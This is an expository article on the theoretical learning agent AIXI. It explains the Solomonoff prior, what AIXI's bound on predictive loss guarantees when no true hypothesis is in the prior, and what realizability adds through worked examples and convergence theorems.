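# AIXI without a true hypothesis: what its bound on predictive loss guarantees and what it does not

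## AIXI, its prior and the realizability assumption

AIXI is a mathematical model of an ideal learning agent. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed it in 2000 to describe how an agent should act if it has unlimited computing power but does not know what kind of world it will act in. AIXI combines Ray Solomonoff's 1960s work on induction with decision theory. Solomonoff's method predicts any sequence of data by averaging over every computable explanation, giving simpler ones more weight. Following decision theory, AIXI uses such predictions to choose the action with the highest expected reward. AIXI is uncomputable, so nobody can run it, but researchers use it as a standard against which to compare agents that do run.

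Most proved results about AIXI assume that the true environment is one of the hypotheses it averages over. One guarantee holds without this assumption, which is that AIXI's total predictive loss exceeds that of any computable predictor by at most a fixed amount, whatever the world is like. In *Embedded Agency*, a survey of the obstacles to a theory of agents that are part of their own world, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) drew attention to how much this guarantee leaves out.

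### The agent and its environment

AIXI belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. At each time step, the agent takes an action and the environment returns an observation and a reward. The history is the record of all actions, observations and rewards so far. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, Leike's doctoral thesis (2016), gives the example of a robot. Its actions are the movements of its motors and the data it sends over a network, its observations are the readings of its cameras and other sensors, and its reward comes from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether it has reached a goal. The theory does not require that the robot can observe everything relevant or recover from its mistakes.

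*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) models the agent and the environment as two machines joined by two tapes. The agent writes its action on one tape, and the environment reads it and writes an observation and a reward on the other. Each machine also has a working memory that the other cannot access. So the agent is not part of the environment, and nothing in the environment can damage or rewrite it.

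If the agent knew its environment, it would only have to plan, choosing from all possible courses of action the one with the highest expected sum of rewards over its lifetime. AIXI does not know its environment, so it uses a weighted average of the predictions of different hypotheses, called the mixture. A hypothesis is a probability distribution over sequences of observations and rewards, given the agent's actions. The hypothesis class consists of all hypotheses with positive initial weight.

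### The Solomonoff prior

The starting weights, or prior, come from a thought experiment. A universal Turing machine is a mathematical model of a computer that can run any program. Feed such a machine, *U*, with random bits, one fair coin flip after another, and ask how likely its output is to begin with a given string *x*. This probability is the Solomonoff prior:

$$M(x)=\sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*}2^{-\ell(p)}$$

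The sum runs over the programs *p* that make the machine print something beginning with *x*, and ℓ(*p*) is the length of *p* in bits. A ten-bit program contributes 1/1024, the chance of producing it with ten fair coin flips. A string of a million ones has a fairly high probability because a short program prints it, whereas a typical random string of a million bits has no program much shorter than itself.

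Such a prior can describe random worlds as well as deterministic ones, even though a program always prints the same thing. As Demski and Garrabrant explain, the first coin flips can spell out an instruction to use all the later ones as a source of randomness, so the machine can simulate a biased coin or a noisy sensor. *M* can therefore also be described as a mixture of hypotheses, which Leike gives as equivalent to the first description. Each hypothesis is a probability distribution, weighted by about 2 to the minus the length of its shortest program. These lengths depend somewhat on the choice of *U*, but changing the machine alters every weight by at most a constant factor, which can be large.

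The class behind this mixture, AIXI's universal class, contains all "lower semicomputable semimeasures", including every computable distribution. A semimeasure is like a probability distribution except that some probability may go missing as a string grows longer. For example, a program that prints 01 and then nothing more counts towards *M*(01) but towards neither *M*(010) nor *M*(011). *M* is uncomputable because its exact value depends on which programs will ever print the string, and no general procedure can determine that for programs that are still running. One can, however, run all programs side by side and add the weight of each when it prints the string. This total rises towards *M*, but one can never tell how far below *M* it still is. Quantities that a computation can approach from below in this way are called lower semicomputable. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) states that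 *M* is a lower semicomputable semimeasure but is neither computable nor a proper probability measure.

### Learning and acting

AIXI learns by Bayes' rule. After the data *x*, the weight of a hypothesis *h* is

$$w(h\mid x)=w(h)\,\frac{h(x)}{M(x)}$$

where *w*(*h*) is its prior weight and *h*(*x*) the probability it gave to the data. This is the posterior weight. A hypothesis gains when it gave the data a higher probability than the mixture did, and otherwise it loses or stays level. Take a small class of just two hypotheses about a coin, one with a 75% chance of heads and one with 25%, each with prior weight one half: after a single head their posterior weights are 3/4 and 1/4. The rule only redistributes weight. A hypothesis that starts with none will never have any, however well it would have predicted.

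To act, AIXI looks ahead from the current step *k* to the last step *m* of its lifetime. Demski and Garrabrant write the whole agent in one line:

$$a_k:=\arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,a_1\ldots a_m)=o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum adds the weights of all environment programs *q* that, given the actions, print exactly the observations and rewards in question, including those AIXI has already received. This excludes programs that contradict the history, which is all Bayes' rule amounts to when each program is deterministic. The bracket contains the future rewards. The alternating sums and maxima average over what the environment might return and choose the best action at each step, working backward from the last step to the present one.

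AIXI's choice of action can depend on hypotheses to which it assigns low probability. Suppose that only two programs still fit the history, one three bits long and the other five. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/32, or 80% and 20% after rescaling. If the shorter program is right, action A earns a reward of 1 and action B earns 0. If the longer one is right, A earns 0 and B earns 10. The expected reward is 0.8 for A and 2 for B, so AIXI chooses B, even though A is better under the more probable hypothesis.

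### Realizability, log loss and KL divergence

Realizability is the assumption that the true environment has positive prior weight. The class of two coins satisfies it if the real coin lands heads 75% of the time, and violates it if the real coin is fair. A class that does not contain the true environment is misspecified. Game theorists call realizability a grain of truth, and it is much harder to satisfy in games because each player's environment contains other players who are also learning.

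For the universal class, realizability holds whenever the environment follows some computable distribution. Leike assumes realizability throughout and calls the assumption rather weak for classes this large. But it can fail, because a coin whose chance of heads is an uncomputable real number lies outside the class, and no experiment could show that a physical coin is not of this kind.

Two quantities measure how well an agent predicts. Log loss is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the agent gave to what then happened, so a forecast of 1/8 for the actual outcome costs 3 bits. The losses of successive predictions add up to the log loss on the whole sequence. The second quantity, the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence, is the expected extra log loss of predicting with one distribution *Q* when another, *P*, generates the data:

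$$\mathrm{KL}(P,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\log_2\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

Predicting heads with probability 75% on every toss of a fair coin has an expected log loss about 0.21 bits per toss higher than predicting it with probability 50%. The KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions agree, and exchanging *P* and *Q* generally changes its value. When a class is misspecified, KL divergence gives a sense in which one wrong hypothesis can be closer to the truth than another.

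### What may fail without a true hypothesis

Demski and Garrabrant observe that Bayesian reasoning makes some sense even when realizability fails. They propose treating the hypotheses as experts and the posterior weights as the agent's trust in each. On any data sequence, however long, the agent's total log loss exceeds that of a given expert by at most minus the logarithm of the expert's prior weight. For an expert with a prior weight of 1/1024, the difference is at most 10 bits. The proof takes a few lines and does not involve the true environment. Since AIXI's class contains every computable distribution, AIXI has a bound of this kind against every computable predictor.

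For anything beyond this, they warn, the lack of realizability can cause trouble. They name five things that may go wrong:

- The posterior weights may never settle, so that the agent's trust swings between hypotheses forever.
- The agent's probabilities may not be calibrated: events to which it gives 70% may happen much more or much less often than that.
- Its estimates of averages and similar statistics may be arbitrarily bad.
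- Its estimates of latent variables may be bad. These are quantities inside a hypothesis that nobody observes directly, such as the illness behind a set of symptoms.
- It may get the causal structure wrong, that is, which things bring about which.

They write almost nothing else about the five items, and they give no examples or proofs. The passage first appeared in 2018 in *Embedded World-Models*, a web post by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where both men worked. They write only that these failures "can" or "may" happen when a class lacks the true hypothesis, which is weaker than claiming that they happen to AIXI. A failure that is easy to produce with two coins might be impossible in a class that contains every computable distribution, because the larger class may contain another hypothesis that predicts better and gains the weight. Each item therefore has to be checked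 separately in the larger class.

A reader of the forum version of *Embedded World-Models* asked how AIXI could even be defined when the actual world has zero prior probability. AIXI's formula does not refer to the true environment. It requires only that *M* assign nonzero probability to the history so far, and *M* does so for every finite history, because some program prints each one. AIXI therefore always has a next prediction and a next action, even in a world that no program describes.

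### Computable rivals and a computable world

People often say that AIXI assumes a computable world. Hutter writes that its only assumption about the environment is that some computable distribution generates it. Demski and Garrabrant prefer to say that AIXI assumes all possible algorithms are computable, not that the world is. On their reading, AIXI aims to predict nearly as well as the programs in its prior, and none of those programs has to be a true description of the world.

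The two statements apply to different theorems. Hutter's premise belongs to results in which AIXI's probabilities converge to the true ones. These results require the true hypothesis to be in AIXI's class. The loss bound does not, because it only compares AIXI with competing predictors on the same data. Demski and Garrabrant's reading is therefore sound for prediction, if the only goal is low loss. It does not extend to AIXI's actions because, as they note, the known optimality results for actions all assume realizability.

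Their larger worry, which they illustrate with the uncomputable world, is that AIXI must be far larger than the world it models. This imbalance comes from trying to match every computable predictor. Take any computable predictor, and let each new bit of a sequence be the value to which it assigns the lower probability. The predictor then loses at least one bit at every step. But the sequence is itself computable, so a second program predicts it perfectly, and the gap between their losses grows without limit. Leike uses this construction, which he credits to Shane Legg, to show that no predictor can learn everything. It also shows that a predictor that keeps up with all computable predictors cannot itself be computable.

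AIXI's mixture is lower semicomputable, but *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that the agent that plans with it is not. An environment that contains a second AIXI therefore falls outside the class of environments that the mixture covers. The paper takes this as a reason to widen the class.

Demski and Garrabrant's objection about size is that a real agent is part of its world and smaller than the whole, so it cannot store even one exact model of that world, let alone all the possible ones. This differs from the familiar objection that AIXI takes too much computation to run. They are willing to study things that nobody could run if doing so explains something about agents that can exist, but they doubt that studying AIXI does this.

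One commenter on *Embedded World-Models* went further and argued that ideals of this type are of no use to agents that someone could build. Any such agent is a single member of the class that the ideal averages over, the commenter argued, and the ideal describes only the extra advantage of averaging, which no real agent can do. Another commenter replied that engineers often start from an ideal and add assumptions until it becomes practicable. The reply is stronger on the narrow question of the loss bound, because the bound holds for a Bayesian mixture over any class, even one with only two hypotheses. But a small class is unlikely to contain the truth, and a failure that occurs only in small classes is no less serious for an agent that has to use one.

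## The bound on predictive loss and how it is proved

### Dominance and the proof

For any finite or countable class of hypotheses, write ξ(*x*) for the probability that the agent's mixture gives to the data *x*:

$$\xi(x)=\sum_{h} w(h)\,h(x)$$

For AIXI's universal class, ξ is *M*. No term of the sum is negative, so the sum is at least as large as any single term:

$$\xi(x)\ \ge\ w(h)\,h(x)\qquad\text{for every } h \text{ and every } x$$

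This is dominance, which Hutter, in *Convergence and Loss Bounds for Bayesian Sequence Prediction*, calls the most interesting property of the mixture. If a hypothesis has a prior weight of 1/8, the mixture gives every sequence at least an eighth of the probability that the hypothesis gives it. Now take minus the base-2 logarithm of both sides, which reverses the inequality:

$$-\log_2\xi(x)\ \le\ -\log_2 h(x)\;-\;\log_2 w(h)$$

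The left side is the agent's total log loss on *x*, and −log₂ *h*(*x*) is the hypothesis's. The agent's regret is the difference between the two losses, so it is at most −log₂ *w*(*h*).

No step of the proof depends on where *x* came from. An opponent who knows the agent's probabilities could choose each symbol to maximize the agent's loss, but every hypothesis with an appreciable prior weight would then have a large loss too. Ryabko (2020), in *Universal time-series forecasting with mixture predictors*, derives the same inequality for the expected loss on data from an arbitrary source, with a constant that depends only on the prior weight. The same proof applies to an agent that acts, where *x* is the record of observations and rewards and every probability is conditional on the actions the agent took.

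With the prior weights of the universal class, AIXI's regret against a hypothesis *h* is at most about the length in bits of the shortest program for *h*. The intuition comes from data compression. One way to compress the data is to send the program for *h*, then the data encoded using *h*'s probabilities. The message is as long as the program plus the log loss of *h*, and *M*'s log loss exceeds this total by at most a constant. If the program is 500 bits long, AIXI's average excess loss over *h* after a million observations is at most about 0.0005 bits per observation. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) states the general result that the bound does not grow with the number of observations, so the expected excess per symbol tends to zero.

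Because *M* is a semimeasure, its probabilities for the next symbol can add up to less than 1. The missing probability can only increase *M*'s log loss, and the bound already includes this increase. One can also rescale the probabilities to add up to 1. This never lowers any of them, so the bound still holds. The details of the universal machine don't matter either. *Predictions and algorithmic statistics for infinite sequence* (2020) calls a lower semicomputable semimeasure universal if it dominates all the others up to a constant factor, and uses only this property to bound *M*'s prediction errors.

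The bound is weak for long programs. For any sequence of *n* bits, a program slightly longer than *n* bits can contain the whole sequence and print it. This program has no loss on that sequence, but the bound allows AIXI a regret of more than *n* bits against it, while an agent that gave every bit a probability of one half would lose only *n*. A predictor that needs a one-gigabyte table has a program of about eight billion bits, so the bound against it is useless until the agent has seen several billion bits of data. The best value of the bound also can't be computed in general. As Leike points out about a related bound on errors, there may always be a shorter program for the same predictions, and no algorithm can reliably find the shortest. Any known program still gives a valid bound, though it may be loose.

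### Regret as a change in posterior weight

Bayes' rule multiplies the prior weight of a hypothesis by *h*(*x*)/ξ(*x*). Taking logarithms gives an exact expression for the regret:

$$\log_2 w(h\mid x)-\log_2 w(h)\;=\;\log_2\frac{h(x)}{\xi(x)}\;=\;\text{regret against } h$$

So the agent's regret against a hypothesis is the logarithm of its posterior weight minus the logarithm of its prior weight. In the earlier coin example, the two hypotheses give heads a 75% and a 25% chance, and each has a prior weight of 1/2. The mixture gives heads a probability of 1/2, so if the first toss is heads, the agent's loss is 1 bit. The 75% hypothesis has a loss of 0.415 bits, so the agent's regret against it is 0.585 bits. The weight of that hypothesis rises from 1/2 to 3/4, and log₂(3/4) − log₂(1/2) is also 0.585. The 25% hypothesis has a loss of 2 bits, so the agent's regret against it is −1 bit, and its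 weight halves to 1/4.

This identity also gives a second proof of the bound. No posterior weight can exceed 1, so its logarithm is at most zero, and the regret is at most −log₂ *w*(*h*). This also explains Demski and Garrabrant's remark that an agent comes to precisely copy an expert before it has lost more than the bound allows. The agent's regret against an expert grows only when the expert's weight grows. When the weight reaches 1, the agent's predictions are the same as the expert's, so it can fall no further behind. The weight reaches 1 only if every other hypothesis has given the data a probability of zero. Otherwise the weight can only approach 1, and the regret can only approach the bound.

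The bound covers the whole history from the first observation, and the agent can do much worse over a stretch that starts later. Suppose a hypothesis has a prior weight of 1/1024 and predicts badly until its total loss is 90 bits greater than the agent's. By the identity, its posterior weight is then 2⁻¹⁰⁰. If the world changes so that this hypothesis predicts well and all the others predict badly, the agent may lose up to 100 bits more than the hypothesis from that point on. Its regret over the whole history would still be at most 10 bits.

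Unlike a small class, the universal class remedies this, because it also contains a program that uses the old predictor until the change and the new one afterwards. This program must contain both predictors and the time of the change, and specifying a time within the first million steps takes about 20 bits. AIXI's total loss therefore exceeds the best switching predictor's by at most about the length of this program.

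### A fair coin and two biased hypotheses

The bound can guarantee little when the hypothesis class is poor. For example, an agent might predict repeated tosses of a fair coin using only two hypotheses, that the chance of heads is 0.4 and that it is 0.6, each with a prior weight of one half. Neither is true, so the class is misspecified. Since −log₂(1/2) is 1, the agent's total loss never exceeds that of either hypothesis by more than 1 bit, however many tosses there are.

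Under the 0.6 hypothesis, a head costs 0.737 bits and a tail 1.322 bits. On a fair coin these average 1.029 bits per toss, and the 0.4 hypothesis has the same average by symmetry. A predictor that gives heads a probability of one half loses exactly 1 bit per toss. The difference of about 0.029 bits is the KL divergence of each hypothesis from the truth. Suppose that 1,000 tosses produce 520 heads and 480 tails:

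| Predictor | Total log loss (bits) |
|---|---|
| Fair coin (the truth) | 1000.0 |
| Heads 0.6 | 1017.7 |
| Mixture | 1018.7 |
| Heads 0.4 | 1041.1 |

The mixture is 1 bit behind the better hypothesis and more than 22 bits ahead of the other, as the bound permits. But it is almost 19 bits behind the truth, and the gap keeps growing, to about 29,000 bits after a million tosses. An excess of heads or tails gives one of the two hypotheses a small advantage, but this grows only with the square root of the number of tosses, while the total loss, at 0.029 bits per toss, grows in proportion to the number of tosses.

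With worse hypotheses, the same bound permits a far larger loss. If the two hypotheses are 0.01 and 0.99, each loses about 2.3 bits per toss more than the fair coin does. The agent still has a regret of at most 1 bit against either of them, but it would do much better by predicting one half every time.

This cannot happen in the universal class, because a short program describes a fair coin. AIXI's loss exceeds the fair-coin hypothesis's loss by at most about the length of that program. AIXI's probabilities also converge to one half, because the true hypothesis is in the class.

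### Log loss and the number of wrong guesses

The bound concerns log loss, and an agent with low log loss may still make many wrong guesses. For example, suppose it rains in a town on half of all days. Each day, a "confident" hypothesis assigns a probability of 0.9999 to either rain or dry weather, and the weather it favors occurs 90% of the time. A "cautious" hypothesis assigns rain a probability of about one half every day. The agent starts with equal weight on both hypotheses and always guesses the weather that is more probable under its mixture.

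The confident hypothesis gives much better guesses. But it makes one mistake every ten days on average, and each mistake adds −log₂ 0.0001, or about 13.3 bits, of log loss. It therefore loses about 1.33 bits per day on average, against 1 bit for the cautious hypothesis. After 100 days, the odds against the confident hypothesis are typically several billion to one. The agent then gives almost all its weight to the cautious hypothesis and guesses wrong 50% of the time, when following the confident one would have made it wrong only 10% of the time.

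In this example, the cautious hypothesis gives rain a probability of 51% instead of exactly one half, which increases its loss by less than a thousandth of a bit. Once the weight of the confident hypothesis falls below about 2%, the agent guesses rain every day. At exactly one half, the cautious hypothesis would favour neither outcome, so the confident hypothesis would decide every guess, however small its weight, and the agent would still be right on 90% of days.

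If the confident hypothesis is computable, the universal class also contains a corrected version, a slightly longer program that makes the same guesses but gives them a probability of 0.9 instead of 0.9999. This corrected hypothesis loses 0.47 bits per day, about half as much as the cautious one. If each day's guess has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, the corrected hypothesis is the true one, and AIXI's guesses will be wrong 10% of the time in the long run.

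If the mistakes follow some other pattern, the bound alone guarantees less than this. When there are two possible outcomes and the agent guesses the more probable one, a wrong guess means the agent gave the actual outcome a probability of at most one half, which is a log loss of at least 1 bit. The number of wrong guesses is therefore at most the total log loss in bits. Applied to the corrected hypothesis, the bound shows only that AIXI is wrong on at most about 47% of days in the long run.

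In *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification*, Grünwald and Langford show that adding the correct error rate does not always cure the failure. They study classification, where an agent sees the features of an example and predicts its label, 0 or 1. Each hypothesis consists of a classifier, which guesses the label, and a fixed error rate, the supposed chance that the guess is wrong. For some problems, the Bayesian agent's error rate stays well above that of the best classifier in the class no matter how much data it receives, even though the class includes the hypothesis that pairs this classifier with its actual error rate. That hypothesis may even have a prior weight close to 1.

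In the construction, a fair coin decides the label of each example, and one good classifier uses a feature that is wrong 20% of the time. Infinitely many bad classifiers each use a different feature. On easy examples all these other features equal the label, and on hard examples each is an independent coin flip. If 72% of examples are hard, each bad classifier is wrong 36% of the time. But some of them will, by luck, be right on every example so far. After *m* examples, about one in 2 to the power 0.72*m* bad classifiers has been this lucky. If the prior weights fall off slowly, roughly as 1/*k* for the *k*-th classifier, the first lucky one has a prior penalty of about 0.72*m* bits. The good classifier's mistakes give it a slightly larger penalty, about 0.722*m* bits, even with the correct error rate. So for large *m* the posterior weight goes to lucky classifiers, which are wrong on 36%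 of new examples. As these make mistakes, the weight moves to others that have been right so far.

The construction produces the largest excess, up to 16 percentage points, when the best error rate is 20%. Grünwald and Langford also prove an upper limit on the agent's error rate, using the fact that each wrong guess adds at least 1 bit of loss. For example, if the best classifier is wrong 1% of the time, the Bayesian agent's average error rate is at most about 8% in the long run. A rule that picks the classifier with the lowest total of past errors plus a penalty for low prior weight reaches the best error rate in the class on every such problem, using the same data.

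AIXI would avoid this particular failure, because its class contains more than pairs of a classifier and a fixed error rate. A program could check twenty of the other features. If they all agree, the example is almost certainly easy and they give its label. If they disagree, the program can use the good classifier. It would be wrong on only about 14% of examples and would have a lower log loss than any hypothesis in the original class. But a richer class does not always lead to fewer errors. Grünwald and Langford considered adding all mixtures of hypotheses to their class and concluded that this may fail too, because the distribution with the smallest KL divergence from the truth can predict less accurately than the best of the original classifiers.

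For measures of loss other than log loss, the known guarantees for Bayesian mixtures need stronger premises. Hutter allows any loss between 0 and 1 per step, which includes counting errors, and compares the Bayesian agent with one that knows the true distribution. If the informed agent has an expected total loss of *L*, the Bayesian agent's expected loss is larger by at most

$$2D+2\sqrt{L\,D},\qquad D\le\ln\frac{1}{w}$$

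where *w* is the prior weight of the true hypothesis. With a weight of 1/1024 and 10,000 unavoidable errors, this comes to about 540 additional errors. But the result holds only in expectation, and only if the true hypothesis is in the class. Hutter himself contrasts it with bounds for other methods of combining experts, which hold on every sequence.

### Classes too large for positive weights

The proof requires every hypothesis to have a positive prior weight, which is impossible when there are uncountably many. At most ten hypotheses can have a weight of 1/10 or more, at most a hundred can have 1/100 or more, and so on, so only countably many can have positive weight. An agent can spread its prior continuously over an uncountable class, but then −log₂ *w*(*h*) is infinite for each hypothesis and the bound guarantees nothing.

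This need not do any harm. Laplace's rule spreads the prior evenly over all possible biases of a coin. After *k* ones in *n* tosses, it gives the next one a probability of (*k*+1)/(*n*+2). It gives the whole sequence of *n* tosses a probability of 1/((*n*+1)*N*), where *N* is the number of sequences of that length with the same number of ones. Even the best bias in hindsight gives the sequence a probability of at most 1/*N*, so the regret is at most log₂(*n*+1), or about 20 bits after a million tosses. The regret stays small because biases close to the best one predict almost as well and together have enough prior weight.

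Ryabko (2016), in *Things Bayes can't do*, constructs a class where this kind of help is missing. He starts with a coin that shows 1 a third of the time and 0 otherwise, and takes all its typical infinite sequences, in which the share of ones tends to one third. Each sequence has one hypothesis, which gives 1 a probability of 1/3 and 0 a probability of 2/3 as long as the data match that sequence. At the first mismatch, the hypothesis switches to predicting the symbol 2 forever.

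Suppose the data follow one of the typical sequences. The hypothesis built on that sequence predicts like the coin throughout and loses about 0.918 bits per step. A predictor that uses the coin's probabilities does equally well on every typical sequence, and it can be defined without reference to any particular one. To match the class on other data, such as sequences that end in an endless run of 2s, Ryabko averages the coin with two further distributions, which adds only a constant to the loss.

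A Bayesian mixture over the class does far worse. After *T* steps, only the hypotheses whose own sequences begin with the observed data give that data a positive probability, and each gives it the same probability as the coin does. The mixture's probability is therefore the coin's probability multiplied by the total prior weight of these hypotheses. About 2 to the power 0.918*T* typical beginnings of length *T* must share a total prior weight of 1, so on average over typical sequences, the small weight of the matching hypotheses adds at least about 0.918*T* bits to the loss. The total is then about 1.84 bits per step, which is twice the coin's loss and more than the 1.58 bits lost by giving all three symbols equal probability. No prior avoids this, since more weight on some beginnings leaves less for others.

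So the regret of every Bayesian mixture over this class grows in proportion to the number of steps, while another predictor's average regret tends to zero. Ryabko traces the failure to the low probability that each hypothesis already gives to its own sequence, which leaves no room for any further penalty. He argues that other general methods of combining experts would fail here too, and that a good predictor for this class has to come from outside it. But if the true distribution is in the class, Ryabko (2016) proves in *Universality of Bayesian mixture predictors* that some mixture of countably many members always attains the best possible worst-case average loss in the long run, however large the class is. He recommends choosing a class large enough to contain the truth, even if the best achievable loss over such a class is high.

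The theorem does not apply to countable classes, because all their members can have positive prior weight. Ryabko's example weights the *k*-th hypothesis by 1/(*k*(*k*+1)), which makes the regret against each one a constant. AIXI's universal class is countable, since each of its hypotheses has a program and every program is a finite string of bits. It contains only Ryabko's computable hypotheses, and most typical sequences are uncomputable. But it also contains the biased coin itself, which has a short program. On any typical sequence, AIXI's loss exceeds the coin's by at most a constant, and the coin's loss equals that of the hypothesis built on that sequence. AIXI's loss therefore exceeds that hypothesis's loss by at most a constant, even when the hypothesis is missing from AIXI's class.

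## What a true hypothesis in the prior adds, and when one can be had

### From certainty to truth

The loss bound compares the agent with a rival predictor on the same data, whatever the data are. Realizability adds a link between the agent's probabilities and the true ones. Write μ for the true environment and *w* for its prior weight. For any event *A*, including events about the endless future such as "heads will come up infinitely often", the mixture's probability is a weighted sum over all hypotheses, and one of its terms is *w* μ(*A*). Therefore

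$$\mu(A)\ \le\ \frac{\xi(A)}{w}$$

If the agent gives an event probability zero, the event's true probability is also zero, so anything the agent is certain will happen has true probability one. When the agent gives an event a small probability, the true probability is also bounded, but less tightly. If the true hypothesis has a prior weight of 1/1024, an event to which the agent gives one chance in a million has a true probability of at most about one in a thousand.

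Without realizability, the agent can be certain of something false. Suppose it predicts a fair coin with only two hypotheses, that the probability of heads is 0.4 and that it is 0.6. The agent is then certain that the share of heads will tend to 0.4 or 0.6, but the share tends to 0.5. If the prior gave the fair coin a weight of even one in a billion, the agent could not be certain that the share would tend to 0.4 or 0.6.

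The environment μ is absolutely continuous with respect to ξ when every event of ξ-probability zero also has μ-probability zero. Positive prior weight on μ guarantees this, and some of the theorems below need nothing more. The theorems are all proved by first showing that a Bayesian agent assigns probability one to learning in some sense. Realizability then implies that this learning also has probability one under the true environment μ. Dawid's calibration theorem, which concerns the match between forecasts and frequencies, is another result of this type.

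### Why the posterior weights settle

On average, a Bayesian agent expects its posterior weights to stay where they are. Take again the two hypotheses that give heads a 75% and a 25% chance. After one head the first has a weight of 3/4, and the mixture gives a second head a probability of 5/8. A second head would raise the weight to 9/10, and a tail would lower it to 1/2. The average, 5/8 × 9/10 + 3/8 × 1/2, is 3/4 again. The same cancellation happens for every hypothesis *h* and all data *x*:

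$$\sum_a \xi(a\mid x)\,w(h\mid xa)=\sum_a \xi(a\mid x)\,w(h\mid x)\frac{h(a\mid x)}{\xi(a\mid x)}=w(h\mid x)$$

Probabilists call a quantity with this property a martingale. Joseph Doob proved that a martingale with fixed upper and lower bounds converges with probability one. The reason can be illustrated with a gambler who trades a ticket whose price is always the current weight. She buys when the price falls below 0.4 and sells when it rises above 0.6, so each completed trade earns her at least 0.2. The most she can lose is the price of one unsold ticket, which is at most 0.4. The expected change in the price is always zero, so her expected profit is also zero, and the expected number of completed trades is therefore at most two. A weight that kept falling below 0.4 and rising above 0.6 forever would allow infinitely many trades, so this has probability zero.

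This argument uses the agent's own probabilities, so it shows that the agent is certain its weights will settle. They do settle if the true environment has positive prior weight.

Realizability also keeps the weight of the true hypothesis away from zero. When μ generates the data, the ratio ξ(*x*)/μ(*x*) starts at 1 and does not rise on average, so the chance that it ever reaches 1,000 is at most 1 in 1,000. Likewise, the chance that ξ ever gets 90 bits ahead of μ is at most 2⁻⁹⁰. A false hypothesis can easily fall 90 bits behind and then become the best predictor after the world changes. This is practically impossible for a true hypothesis, because it allows from the start for any change that is part of the true environment.

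The true hypothesis need not end up with all the weight. Two hypotheses that make the same predictions about all future data keep the same relative weights forever, because no observation can be evidence for one over the other.

### Merging of opinions

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that the agent's forecasts come to agree with the true probabilities over the whole future. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* restates the theorem for agents that act. It measures disagreement by total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event:

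$$D(\mu,\xi\mid x)=\sup_A\,\bigl|\mu(A\mid x)-\xi(A\mid x)\bigr|$$

If μ has positive prior weight, this distance tends to zero with true probability one as the data *x* grow. The events include tomorrow's observation, the average over the next thousand years, and whether something will ever happen.

The reason is that the posterior weight of the true hypothesis, *w* μ(*x*)/ξ(*x*), converges to a positive value. Once it has nearly converged, future data will hardly change it. Bayes' rule changes the weight whenever the true hypothesis and the mixture give the data noticeably different probabilities, so by then the two must give almost the same probabilities to nearly everything that may yet happen.

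The theorem does not assume that the world is stationary or that the future resembles the past, so it is useful for a world with other agents, who change as they learn. For an agent that acts, the agreement covers only the consequences of the actions it takes, which is one reason good prediction does not guarantee good actions.

### Solomonoff's convergence theorem

Blackwell and Dubins's theorem does not tell how fast the forecasts improve. Solomonoff's theorem does, though only for the next observation. Write *K*(μ) for the length in bits of the shortest program for μ, and let the prior weight be 2 to the power −*K*(μ). Then

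$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\mathbf{E}\sum_a\bigl(\mu(a\mid x_{<t})-M(a\mid x_{<t})\bigr)^2\ \le\ K(\mu)\ln 2$$

where *x* with the subscript <*t* is the data before step *t*, and **E** is the average over data from the true environment. The squared errors of all forecasts, over an infinite future, have a finite expected total. If the program for μ is 500 bits long, the total is at most 347.

The proof in Hutter starts from the loss bound with the true hypothesis μ as the competitor, so the agent's total expected regret is at most *K*(μ) bits. This total is a sum over steps, and the expected regret at each step is the KL divergence of the agent's forecast from the true one. These divergences are never negative, so a finite total forces them toward zero. The squared error at each step is at most the KL divergence in nats, and the factor ln 2 converts bits to nats. A small total regret against a false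 hypothesis does not make the forecasts similar, because negative expected regret at some steps can cancel positive expected regret at others.

The theorem also limits the expected number of bad forecasts. With the 500-bit program, AIXI's probability for a given symbol is off by more than 0.1 on at most about 34,700 steps in expectation. But the bound doesn't limit how late those steps can come. A short program can describe a world that stays the same for a trillion steps and then changes, and AIXI may make some of its errors only after the change.

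Even when the errors shrink to zero, the agent may misjudge rare events by a growing factor. Hutter gives an example with two hypotheses about a sequence of zeros and ones. The true one gives a 1 at step *t* the probability 1/(2*t*³), and the false one gives it 1/(2*t*²). With probability of about 45%, no 1 ever appears. If that happens and both hypotheses started with equal weight, their posterior weights settle at about 56% for the true one and 44% for the false one, and further zeros barely change them. At step 1,000 the agent gives a 1 a probability of about one in 4.5 million, when the true probability is one in two billion. The difference is tiny, but the estimate is more than 400 times too high, and that factor keeps growing. This would matter to an agent that weighs a very large loss against a very small probability.

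All these results hold with probability one, so they allow exceptions. In particular, *M* need not converge on every Martin-Löf random sequence, meaning every sequence that passes all the tests for randomness that a computation can carry out. Hutter and Andrej Muchnik constructed a universal mixture and a random sequence on which its forecasts do not converge to the true probabilities. The theorem still holds because such sequences together have probability zero, but it does not guarantee convergence on every random sequence. They also constructed predictors that do converge on all random sequences, though these predictors are not universal.

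### A coin with an uncomputable bias

A coin whose bias is an uncomputable number has no true hypothesis in AIXI's class. A bias drawn uniformly from between 0 and 1 is uncomputable with probability one, because there are only countably many computable numbers.

Laplace's rule, the even mixture over all possible biases, is in the class and does nearly as well. Its forecasts converge to the true bias by the law of large numbers, whether or not that bias is computable. Its regret reaches the limit of log₂(*n*+1) bits only on extreme sequences such as an unbroken run of heads. On typical data, its loss is only about ½ log₂ *n* bits more than that of forecasting with the true bias. For a million tosses, Laplace's rule gives every possible number of heads the same probability, about one in a million, while a coin with a bias close to one half gives each of the most likely numbers a probability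 of about one in 1,250. Both give equal probability to all orders of a given number of heads, so the true bias gives a typical sequence about 800 times the probability that Laplace's rule does, a difference of a little under 10 bits.

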